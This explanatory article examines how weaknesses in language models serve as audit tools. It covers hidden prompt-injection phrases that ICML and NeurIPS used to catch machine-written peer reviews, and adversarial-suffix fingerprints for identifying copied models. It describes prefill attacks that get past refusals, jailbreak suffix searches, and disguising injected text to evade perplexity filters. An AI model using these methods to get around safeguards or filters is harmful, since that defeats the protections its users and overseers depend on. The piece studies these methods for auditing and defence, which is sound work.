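# Using model vulnerabilities as instruments for auditing and verification

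## How a weakness in a model can serve as a test

A vulnerability-based audit exploits a weakness in an AI model to establish a fact about the model, its maker or its user. Security engineers normally treat such weaknesses as faults. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists them as attacks and pairs them with defences. Other people have found uses for these weaknesses. Exploiting one can sometimes help a company learn whether a rival has copied its model, or a conference learn whether its reviewers have handed papers to a chatbot, even when the rival or reviewers do not want to say. However, developers have good reasons to repair weaknesses, and a repair can disable the test as well as the attack.

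### How a chat model works

A chat model is a program that continues text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers produce this ability in pre-training by adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of books, web pages and code.

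*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a text predictor becomes an assistant. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model further by reinforcing helpful and accurate lines and discouraging harmful ones. The Assistant's persona and its refusals form at this stage.

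A company that offers the model to the public can also add a system prompt and filters. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Filters are separate programs, often models themselves, that check the model's inputs or outputs and stop exchanges that look harmful.

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's question and any document it opens as one run of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C stresses that a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data; it only predicts the next token. Training can make a model more likely to follow its system prompt than a stray sentence in a document, but this tendency fails in several of the weaknesses below.

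### The weaknesses

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something its training or safeguards are meant to make it refuse. Suppose a school's tutoring model must never give finished answers, and a pupil gets one by asking for a scene in which a teacher reads the solution aloud. Vassilev and colleagues trace hand-made jailbreaks to two causes. The first is a conflict between two aims of training, as in this example, where doing what the user asks means breaking the rule. The second is an input in a form that the model's general training covered but its safety training did not. In both cases the model already had the ability, which is why jailbreaks interest people who want to measure abilities.

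A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material a model reads, which the model follows even though its user did not give it. (Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, and use "direct" for a user who types the overriding instruction.) David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the application. According to NDTV, Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, put a line in a LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan, and a recruiter's message arrived with the recipe in it. The recipe revealed that a machine had written the message, so the same weakness that helps the applicant cheat served here as a test.

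A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A common example is an image classifier that works normally unless the picture contains a small white square, in which case it returns a label chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. Anyone who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find the behaviour by accident.

An extraction attack is a set of queries that recovers something a model holds but should not reveal, such as training text, its system prompt or its internal dimensions. Researchers have shown harmlessly that training text can be extracted by inserting canaries, which are invented, easily recognisable strings, into the training data and then trying to recover them. System prompts can be easier to obtain. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain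 combinations of model and dataset.

Prefilling means writing the opening words of a model's reply, so that the model continues from them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, long offered this as an ordinary feature but has withdrawn it from newer models. An example in Anthropic's *Messages* documentation asks for the Greek name of the Sun, gives three lettered options and begins the reply with "The best answer is (", so the model has little to add except a letter. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling for setting the output format and for keeping a character consistent in role play. Prefilling can also work as an attack. Refusals tend to come at the start of a reply, so if the reply already begins by complying, the model may be most likely to continue complying.

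A fingerprint is a set of queries and expected answers that distinguishes one model and its descendants from all others. It need not involve an attack. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used this harmless defect to build a fingerprint. Bruckner put ten small requests (a random number between 1 and 100, a favourite colour, a coin flip and so on) to 165 models in four languages, thirty times each for most models. An even choice among a hundred numbers would have an entropy, the usual measure of unpredictability, of 6.64 bits. The median over all the tasks and languages was 1.0 bit, the same as a fair coin toss, and the favourite answers differed from model to model. Similar patterns also gave a clue to a model's lineage, meaning the earlier model it was derived from by further training, compression, merging or imitation. Matching each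 model to its nearest neighbour identified the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

### Why a weakness carries information

An auditor who asks a company's model ordinary questions can easily get answers that the company prepared for auditors. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, where regulators and researchers can search the company's advertisements. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements they turned up in Japan, but did not systematically filter out scams.

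A company can pass an audit by altering very few answers. Suppose a regulator tests a lending model on 400 applicants, 200 from each of two groups, and fails it if the approval rates differ by more than a set margin. Each altered answer moves one group's rate by 0.005, so a model that exceeds the margin by 0.01 passes once the company has altered two answers. The regulator could include check questions to which it already knows the model's true answers. But by the formula that Godinot and colleagues give, twenty perfectly disguised check questions among the 400 would expose the two alterations less than 10% of the time. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that an auditor confined to a single audit interface cannot detect any manipulation that satisfies the threshold, so the audit establishes "the compliance of the interface, not the platform".

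These results concern classifiers that answer yes or no, but the same difficulty arises with chat models. It makes a weakness appealing as a test, because exploiting one reveals behaviour that the developer did not stage. A company can prepare a model for the questions it expects much more easily than for a weakness it does not know exists.

A weakness can also serve as a test if it produces a response that only one model, or only a machine, would give. If an online profile tells language models to include a flan recipe in their messages, a human recruiter might send one as a joke, but hardly any would otherwise. There is also no reason to expect an independently trained model to answer a secret trigger with the exact phrase that another model's owner chose.

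Unrehearsed output can still be false. Marks and colleagues prefilled a reply by Claude Opus 4 with the beginning of a private thought about not revealing a secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock motive in stories about hostile AI. They consider it extremely implausible that training had instilled this goal. More likely, the model drew on such stories to continue the text plausibly. A less careful auditor might have mistaken the completion for a confession, so auditors need to check what a weakness brings out against something independent, such as the original of a supposed training document.

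The advantage also shrinks once the developer or provider can recognise the test. Bruckner notes that carefully engineered identification prompts stand out, so a dishonest provider can treat them as a special case. Requests for a random number, by contrast, look like ordinary traffic.

### Detection rate and false-positive rate

Two numbers describe how reliable such a test is. The detection rate is the share of cases with the property that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of cases without the property that it flags anyway. Suppose 100 recruiters use a language model to write to Mattis and 60 of their messages contain a recipe, while 100 others write by hand and one of them adds a recipe for fun. The flan test then has a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A recipe is therefore strong evidence that a model wrote the message, but the lack of one is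 only weak evidence that a person did, since 40 of the model-written messages have none either.

Many tests return a score, and the tester has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as a finding. Bruckner's test measures how far a service's answers are from those of the model it claims to run, on a scale from 0 (identical patterns) to 1 (no overlap). A stricter threshold catches more substitutions but also flags more honest providers. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, both were 7.3%, so the test caught 92.7% of substitutions. An auditor who checked 100 honest services at that threshold would wrongly flag about seven of them. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing which services to investigate further, but it is too high for a public accusation.

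Owners who want to accuse someone of copying their model have reason to establish a test's false-positive rate first. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a test that looks for the owner's fingerprint in 100 responses from a suspect model. Calibration on three base models produced no false matches, but a finite sample can miss rare errors. A test with no false matches in 100 trials may still, at 95% confidence, have a true false-positive rate of almost 3%. The paper therefore takes the highest rate compatible with the calibration data, using the worst of the three models, and calculates that 22 matches out of 100 would be too many to blame on chance.

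### Who tests whom, and with what access

The people who run these tests can have four kinds of relationship with the people they test, and the relationship determines who can remove the weakness.

| Tester | Tested party | Typical question | Who can remove the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a model | Suspected copier | Does this model descend from mine? | The suspected copier |
| Outsider, such as a customer, researcher, regulator or litigant | Developer or provider | Which model is running, what did it train on, are the company's statements true? | The developer or provider |
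| Developer | Its own model | What does the model conceal, and what can it do? | The developer itself |
| Institution, such as a conference | A person who may have used a model | Did this person hand the work to a machine? | Mainly the model's developer, who is not a party to the dispute |

*DNF* (2026) describes the basic form of an owner's test. The publisher sends secret triggers to the suspect model and calculates the share that produce the predefined reply. Like most outsiders, the publisher needs no cooperation beyond being able to query the model.

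This is black-box access, the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access is the ability to inspect or change the model's weights and internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Definitions of grey-box access, which lies between the two, vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a partial view of the internals, such as the log-probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each candidate token. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to a deployment's records, such as logs and system prompts, without the model's weights.

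Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can check whether poisoned training data caused it, and the firm can search its logs for an injected instruction. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause from them, with less confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations, which puts most outside evaluators in the regulator's position. Charnock and colleagues add that the guardrails on a released product can hide the upper limit of the model's capabilities. A weakness is attractive to outsiders largely because they can often exploit it using only text prompts.

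### What counts as a patch

A patch is any change that stops an attack from working. Retraining changes the model, for instance by adding examples of attacks to its safety training or by teaching it to prioritize the system prompt over text from a web page. A filter checks inputs or outputs without changing the model. To protect a system prompt, for example, a company can block any output whose wording is too similar to the prompt's. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

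Developers can also remove an interface feature, such as prefilling or access to log-probabilities. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out the internal dimensions of commercial models. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions may also have drawbacks for legitimate users. Finally, a company can forbid a practice, monitor for it and ban accounts that persist. The weakness remains because nothing technical has changed, but auditors who respect the rules can no longer use it.

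Few patches fully fix a weakness. The UK government announced in December 2025 that testers at its AI Security Institute had needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, up from minutes for the previous generation of models. That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but the testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. David C doubts that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection, because models lack the boundary that a full fix would have to enforce.

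Fixing the weakness can make the test less reliable. An incomplete patch may merely lower the detection rate, and the auditor may not know by how much. A negative result could then mean either that the model lacks the property or that the patch hid it. A patch can also weaken earlier findings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that providers update their models silently, which prevents a black-box investigator from reproducing a result that a court or regulator may want to see reproduced. *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and examines how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Patches can add to that difficulty even when the developer's only aim is to make the model safer.

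## Hidden instructions that exposed machine-written peer reviews

In early 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used prompt injection to check whether its peer reviewers had kept a promise not to use language models. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where other researchers review the papers and recommend which to accept. ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and needed almost 18,000 reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026), a study of the conference carried out with its organisers, found that reviewers who used models in questionable ways often blamed their workload.

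### Two policies and a hidden instruction

ICML divided its reviewers between two policies. Under Policy A they could not use a language model at any stage, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Under Policy B they could use one to understand the paper, explore related work and polish their own text, but they had to judge the paper themselves. Authors could insist on Policy A, and did so for 29% of main-track papers.

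Reviewers also stated a policy preference. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' account, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) stress that everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said that both policies were acceptable. The review form in ICML's instructions then asked reviewers to affirm that they had followed their assigned policy, and warned that a breach could get their own papers rejected.

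The organisers had meanwhile added an instruction to the PDF of each paper that was invisible to a person reading the page but not to a language model processing the file. It told the model to include two phrases in the review, so a reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the form would probably submit both. The organisers had drawn each paper's pair at random from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person then checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

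The test caught 795 Policy A reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers, who are authors required to review in return for submitting, had broken Policy A. The organisers' post originally attributed these rejections to 506 reciprocal reviewers, but a correction on 26 March reduced this to 398. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

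Some of the people caught wrote to the organisers to admit the violation. Agarwal and colleagues do not say how many, but these admissions are evidence from outside the test that at least some of its findings were right.

### How random phrases limit false accusations

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair. Its guarantee is based on the organisers' random draw, so it holds however people write. Rao and colleagues decided against looking for words that chatbots overuse because a reviewer who naturally writes that way would be falsely accused repeatedly, and because people's style changes as they read more machine-written text.

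Suppose the organisers draw one phrase at random from a list of 1,000 and hide it in a paper. A reviewer working unaided uses five phrases from the list. The draw had nothing to do with the review, so the chance that the hidden phrase is among the five is 5 in 1,000. If the organisers decide in advance to ignore any review that contains more than *k* of the *W* phrases on the list, the chance of flagging an innocent reviewer is at most *k*/*W*.

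Even a small chance of falsely flagging each review adds up over thousands of reviews, so Rao and colleagues control the family-wise error rate, the probability of falsely flagging at least one review in the whole collection. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the reviews. With a list of 109,989 invented citations, 10,022 reviews and a permitted error of 5%, the organisers would have to ignore any review containing more than 0.05 × 109,989 / 10,022, or about 0.55, of the listed citations. Any review that contains the hidden citation contains at least one, so the correction would prevent them from flagging any review.

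In Rao and colleagues' method, the organisers count how many of the listed phrases each review contains before checking which phrase went with which review. They add up the counts to get a total, *N*. Each phrase counted has a 1 in *W* chance of being the one drawn for that review. If people wrote all the reviews, the expected number of false flags is therefore *N*/*W*, and the probability of at least one false flag is at most *N*/*W*. When *N*/*W* is within the permitted error, the organisers can flag every review that contains the phrase drawn for it. Otherwise, they first set aside the reviews and phrases that add most to *N*, until *N* is low enough.

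The result depends heavily on the list. Rao and colleagues tried theirs on 10,022 reviews written for another conference, ICLR, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The invented citations were each a common surname and a year, and only about 320 of them appeared in the reviews, so the expected number of false flags was 0.003. A list of 1,000 rare technical terms did far worse because the average review contained 4.6 of them, and flagging every match would have produced about 46 false accusations. The researchers then added 100 machine-written reviews containing hidden phrases and set the permitted error at 1%. The test caught all 100 when the phrases were citations. It caught none when they were technical terms, because it had to set aside so much to stay within the limit.

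ICML made coincidental matches much rarer by requiring two phrases. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2), so the chance of drawing any given pair is 1 in 14.4 billion. Reviewers wrote about 53,000 reviews under Policy A. If each happened to contain exactly one pair from the dictionary, the expected number of false flags would be about 0.000004 (53,000 / 14.4 billion).

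Real reviews may contain more dictionary phrases. If every review contained eight, which form 28 different pairs, the expected number of false flags would rise to 0.0001. Agarwal and colleagues give the same figure for the probability of falsely flagging even one Policy A review. Under the same assumption, the expected number for all of the roughly 91,000 main-track reviews under both policies would still be less than 0.0002.

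This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer's text is independent of the draw. A reviewer who discovers the instruction and quotes the phrases in a complaint breaks that assumption, which is why the human check matters. The reviews need not be independent of one another. The several reviewers of each paper shared a pair of phrases, but the bound adds up the individual probabilities, which is valid even if the errors are linked.

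A match is strong evidence that a model processed the paper and that some of its output reached the review, but it does not show whether the model or the reviewer judged the paper. This made no difference under Policy A, because any deliberate use of a model broke the rule. Under Policy B, a reviewer was allowed to upload the paper and have the model polish a finished review, and the model might add the phrases while doing so. The test also flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 Policy B reviews, and ICML took no action on those it flagged.

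### How much the test missed

The organisers expected to catch only careless cases. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer could remove the instruction or edit the phrases out of the model's output, and that people could know about the hidden text for almost the whole review period because its existence was public. The model could also fail to follow the instruction, though in trials shortly before the submission deadline in January 2026, most of the models tested followed it more than 80% of the time.

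Judging by Kim and colleagues' figures, the detection rate was low. In their anonymous survey in July, after the review process had ended, 91.5% of Policy B reviewers reported using a language model, but the test had flagged only 2.9% of reviews under that policy. Much of this use would never have put the phrases into a review. Among all reviewers who had used a model, the most common purpose was polishing their own writing, which does not require uploading the paper. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem and then writes the review alone is also unlikely to copy the phrases.

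Under Policy A, the test flagged 1.5% of reviews. In the survey, which excluded the people ICML had caught, 22.5% of Policy A reviewers admitted using a model anyway. If the respondents were typical of the roughly 11,300 reviewers under Policy A, the test missed around 2,400 rule-breakers and caught roughly one in six. The share caught may well be lower, since some people will not admit a violation even anonymously. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial classifier of machine-written text. It rated only 52% of the reviews of Policy A papers as fully human-written. Such classifiers make mistakes, but this result also suggests far more model use than the hidden phrases revealed.

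The lack of a match is therefore very weak evidence that a reviewer kept the promise. This weakness matters more for estimating how common the practice is than for punishing individuals. An organiser who took 1.5% as the rate of rule-breaking would underestimate it by a factor of ten or more.

It is also unclear how much harm the rule prevented. ICML moved a random tenth of the papers whose authors would accept Policy B to Policy A. It accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others, and the two groups' average scores were almost identical. Many reviewers broke the rules under both policies, so the experiment does not show that using a model has no effect on decisions. But it does make it hard to justify the 497 rejections by arguing that illicit reviews had distorted the results. Agarwal and colleagues instead defend the penalty as a response to a broken agreement, and pass no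 judgement on the quality of the reviews. Authors who had insisted on Policy A could also fairly expect reviewers to follow it. However, a rejected paper's co-authors lost their submission too, and they may have known nothing about the review.

### The dispute at NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another leading machine learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions, after Shah shared the method with its organisers. The NeurIPS handbook (2026) prohibited reviewers from using language models except on designated papers, where they could use only a model the conference supplied. Around the end of June, The Transmitter's article *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reported a backlash.

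Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which makes some hidden text visible. Auer found an instruction in the first paper, assumed that the authors had planted it, and recommended rejection. Auer withdrew the objection after seeing similar text in a second paper and reading about the practice on Reddit. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it.

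Auer's first assumption was reasonable, because authors do plant such text. Retraction Watch reported in *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) that prompts aimed at AI reviewers had reached published papers. Taylor & Francis retracted one article after its authors confirmed hiding instructions for an AI reviewer, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026). NeurIPS forbids authors to do this, so a reviewer who finds hidden text has good reason to suspect misconduct.

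Rao and colleagues' guarantee covers only false accusations against reviewers, not an author whom a reviewer blames for the organisers' text. ICML had partly addressed this problem on 14 February, two days after reviewing opened, by adding a note to its instructions that it would not penalise papers for prompts that merely tried to detect language models. The NeurIPS committee instead replied individually to reviewers who reported the text, asking them not to hold it against the paper, but this could not help a paper whose reviewer marked it down without reporting anything. A public announcement would have protected authors better, but reviewers would also have learned what to look for. The committee told The Transmitter that it could not discuss the details without making the measure less effective.

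The choice of phrases may also have weakened the test. The Transmitter's examples from NeurIPS include "This work addresses the central challenge", which a person could easily write. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own. If the phrases were also the same from paper to paper, the test lacked the random draw that Rao and colleagues' guarantee requires, and its false-positive rate would depend on how often people use those words. If NeurIPS varied the phrases within a small set of natural-sounding openings, the guarantee could hold, but the test would catch fewer machine-written reviews. Rao and colleagues tried 1,200 such openings on the 2021 reviews. With the permitted error set at 1%, they caught only 6 of the 100 machine-written reviews.

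On LinkedIn, Auer raised a broader objection about trust, calling the measure "a trap that presumes bad faith" and arguing that treating reviewers as suspects damages the relationship on which peer review depends. Atito thought the measure might filter out some bad reviews but would not solve the larger problems of peer review. Atito also thought reviewers get too much of the blame because their failures are the most visible.

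Shah replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for ICML's action because they were tired of colleagues pasting in machine-written reviews without any effort. Shah, who helped invent the method and led its use at ICML, is not a neutral judge of its reception, but several respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey also praised the method. The complaint about bad faith is also weaker against ICML, because its reviewers could ask for a policy that allowed some use of models. Those under Policy A had accepted a specific restriction, and the organisers checked whether they had kept to it.

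### When models stop following hidden text

Developers have good reason to train models to ignore instructions in the documents they read. A model that follows an instruction in a PDF to add two odd phrases to a review might also follow one in a CV to approve the applicant, or one in an email to forward private messages. The conference's instruction has the same form as an attacker's. A developer could try to make an exception for conference organisers, but attackers would then pose as organisers. Training that protects users from such attacks therefore also tends to disable this test.

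Rao and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on papers with instructions in white text to include an invented citation. On average, 98.6% of the reviews included it. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether a paper contained hidden text that would make a machine-written review detectable, it found the citation instruction in only 19% of cases. Sometimes it identified the instruction and still followed it when asked for a review.

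ICML's figure of more than 80% for most models in January 2026 is lower. This is consistent with growing resistance but does not establish it, because ICML tested different models and asked for two arbitrary phrases, whereas Rao and colleagues had asked for one citation. A model may also fail to follow a hidden instruction for reasons unrelated to resistance. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the citation instruction every time in white text, but only 3% of the time when the researchers disguised it with an unusual font. Its software probably read the disguised text differently, since the model had not become more cautious between the two trials. Agarwal and colleagues likewise suspect that their success rates depended on how some models read the PDF. A developer could therefore disable the test by accident while improving how a product reads documents.

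By July 2026, several respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey considered the test "already obsolete" because both reviewers and newer models could get round it. A few reviewers reported using language models to look for prompt injections in the papers they were reviewing, which is a sensible defence against dishonest authors. ICML ran its own detectors for the same purpose. A model that warns its user about hidden text undermines the test more than one that silently ignores the text, because a rule-breaking reviewer then knows exactly what to remove.

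If models became more resistant to hidden instructions, the test would detect fewer machine-written reviews, but its bound on false accusations would not change. That bound depends on the size of the dictionary and the randomness of the draw, so a match would be just as incriminating if models obeyed the instruction 5% of the time as it was when they obeyed it 80% of the time. The lower detection rate would make results from different years harder to compare. If a future conference flagged 0.3% of its reviews instead of 1.5%, the organisers could not tell from that number whether reviewers had become more honest or their chatbots had become more secure.

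## Adversarial prompts that identify a model and its descendants

The phrases that ICML hid in papers showed that a language model had helped write a review, but not which model. Model owners often need to identify the model, because a company can run someone else's model behind its product without saying so, or train a released model a little further and present the result as its own. Licences restrict such uses. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, forbids some deceptive uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. Models also leak. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unidentified model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The chief executive of the French company Mistral then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

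A model can be wrong about what it is. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mistral's Mixtral claimed to be Meta's BlenderBot and OpenChat 3.5 claimed to be GPT-4. A false system prompt made GPT-4 Turbo introduce itself as Claude. In the same paper's tests, three models asked for a random four-digit number always answered 1234. Llama-2-13B-chat always answered 4529, but changing its system prompt made it settle on other numbers. To identify a model, its owner needs an answer that no other model gives and that the model still gives after someone has altered it.

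### A "random" number that gives a model away

TRAP keeps the request for random digits but adds a suffix that makes one model's answer predictable. The model's owner picks a random target number, say 314, and runs a search for a 20-token suffix that makes the model as likely as possible to reply with 314. At each of 1,500 steps, the search uses the model's gradients to estimate which token substitutions would help, tries a sample of them and keeps the best. Other researchers had developed this search in 2023 to find jailbreaks, where the target was the opening words of a compliant answer. The owner sends the request and the finished suffix, which looks like gibberish, to the suspect service, and a reply of 314 counts as a match.

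Finding the adversarial prompts requires white-box access to the owner's model, but testing a suspect model with them requires only black-box access. Anyone can therefore build this kind of fingerprint for a model with published weights. A customer who thinks a service secretly runs a closed model cannot build the fingerprint without help from that model's owner.

If the suffix doesn't steer other models toward the target, an unrelated model has a 1 in 10<sup>*N*</sup> chance of producing an *N*-digit target. That is 1 in 1,000 for three digits, 1 in 10,000 for four and 1 in 100,000 for five. As at ICML, the tester draws the target at random, so a model that always answers 1234 matches only if the tester happened to draw 1234. The chance of matching two separately drawn four-digit numbers would be 1 in 100 million.

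This calculation fails if the suffix hints at the target. Early searches produced suffixes that spelled out part of the target in words, Roman numerals or another language, which could lead other models to output it too. Gubri and colleagues barred number-related tokens from the search, which cut the false-positive rate of four-digit suffixes for Llama-2-7B-chat by a factor of almost thirty. In the main test the rate was still 0.20%, twenty times the theoretical figure. Longer targets were also harder to force, and the detection rate fell from 99.3% with three digits to 95.2% with four and 76.8% with five.

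The suffixes are very specific. Those that made the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 produce the target output never did so with the 13-billion-parameter version. This specificity is useful to an owner looking for an exact copy, but someone who copies a model will often have modified it.

### Hundreds of slight preferences

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed LLMPrint, a method for recognising modified copies of a model. They presented their paper, *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They use "prompt injection" broadly, for any crafted text that overrides a model's default behaviour, even if the user typed it.

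LLMPrint prompts a model for a random word and adds an optimised suffix that narrows the choice to two words of the same kind, such as "wolf" and "bear", leaving the model with only a slight preference between them. The owner repeats this for 300 pairs drawn from 20 categories, and the 300 preferences form the fingerprint.

The search works on the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the scores of the two words, and let *p* be the probability that the model picks the first word when it picks either. The search minimises

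−log *p* + α |*z*₁ − *z*₂| + β max(0, *R* − *z*₁)

where *R* is the combined score of all other tokens, and α and β set the weight of each term. The first term favours the first word, and the second penalises a large gap in either direction. With α at 0.5, the value that Hu and colleagues used, these two terms are smallest at an exact tie. The search can only swap whole tokens, so it will usually end with a slight lean instead. The third term keeps other words out of contention, so that a modified copy still chooses between the same two.

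The fingerprint is distinctive because each preference is slight, and an unrelated model would share it only by chance. Slight preferences are also easy to flip, so the test needs many of them. In trials on variants of Llama-3-8B, the detection rate levelled off at around 95% once the fingerprint contained about 300 prompts.

To test a suspect model, the owner calculates the share of the 300 preferences on which the suspect agrees with the original. Unrelated models also agree with the original on some preferences, so Hu and colleagues measured the agreement of 13 unrelated models, from families such as Gemma, Falcon and GPT-2. They set the threshold at the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations, which 5% of unrelated models would exceed if agreement followed a normal distribution. For example, if unrelated models agreed on 55% of the preferences on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage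 points, the threshold would be 61.6%, and a suspect would have to match at least 185 of the 300.

With grey-box access to log-probabilities, the owner can read each preference from a single query. A list of the 20 most likely tokens, which some commercial services disclose, worked almost as well as the full list. With black-box access, the owner sends each prompt 100 times and counts which of the two words appears more often. This takes 30,000 queries for the whole fingerprint and still gets some preferences wrong. If a model chooses one word 55% of the time and the other 45%, the less likely word will be ahead after 100 draws about 13% of the time.

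Hu and colleagues tested popular variants of five base models. Other developers had trained 463 of these variants further and quantised about 230, meaning they stored the weights less precisely to save memory. The table gives the share of each base model's variants that the test recognised.

| Base model | Further trained, grey-box | Quantised, grey-box | Further trained, black-box | Quantised, black-box |
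|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.6% | 87.5% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 90.3% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.1% | 95.2% | 96.1% | 88.9% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 96.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The false-positive rate was zero in 16 of these 20 conditions and at most 1.5% in the others. However, the unrelated models in each condition were all variants of the other four base models. Hundreds of variants of four models are much weaker evidence than hundreds of independently trained models would be, and the threshold is based on only 13 models. The rate also depends on the settings, rising to 9.3% for the Llama fingerprint when Hu and colleagues sent each prompt 200 times instead of 100.

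Hu and colleagues attribute most of the black-box test's misses to damage to the variants. The further-trained Mistral variants that it missed had lost an average of 22 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But the missed DeepSeek variants had lost only about five, and the analysis does not include the losses of variants that the test caught. Damage may explain some of the misses, but the evidence does not show that it explains most of them.

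In the same study, TRAP recognised 59.6% of the further-trained Llama variants but also flagged 50.0% of the unrelated models. The low detection rate fits TRAP's precision. The false-positive rate is puzzling because Hu and colleagues used three-digit targets, which an unrelated model should match once in 1,000 tries. The way they counted matches may explain the high rate. Gubri and colleagues' own evaluation collected ten answers to each of 100 suffixes. If one match in 1,000 independent answers were enough to flag a model, the test would flag 63% of unrelated models by chance. Requiring several matches would remove most of these errors, so the comparison may be unfair to TRAP.

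### Filters, system prompts and further training

A service's system prompt may hide a fingerprint. Gubri and colleagues found that TRAP worked poorly under some system prompts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SRAF*, found the same problem with a similar fingerprint for Llama-2-7B. Across nine system prompts, including ones for a hiking guide and a tax adviser, only 18% to 48% of the fingerprint's queries produced the chosen reply.

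To fix this, SRAF searches for text that works in several settings at once. Wang and colleagues maximised the average log-probability of the chosen reply over two chat formats and two models: the original and a pruned version, from which other developers had removed much of the network. The success rate under the nine system prompts rose to between 72% and 96%. Hu and colleagues did not vary the system prompt, so it is unclear whether LLMPrint's slight preferences would persist under one.

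A version of Llama 2 trained for mathematics helped little as the second model in the search, even though its weights were almost identical to the original's. The pruned version was much less similar but, unexpectedly, helped far more. Wang and colleagues suspect that pruning forces the search to rely on features that the whole family shares, but they have no theoretical explanation.

Services can also filter out gibberish by rejecting inputs with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Hu and colleagues set such a filter to accept 99.9% of ordinary exam questions, and it blocked 19.3% of LLMPrint's prompts. A dedicated prompt-injection detector blocked 5.0%. With black-box access, the prompts that passed the perplexity filter still identified 92.2% of the further-trained Llama variants, compared with 94.4% before filtering. A stricter filter would block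 more of the fingerprinting prompts but also more legitimate inputs.

Wang and colleagues disguised their text by spreading it across the cells of a table, where odd fragments look less out of place. This made its perplexity largely overlap with that of natural questions. A person might still notice the strange table, and a filter based on something other than perplexity might detect it. Developers have reason to build such a filter because the disguise could also help an attacker hide a jailbreak.

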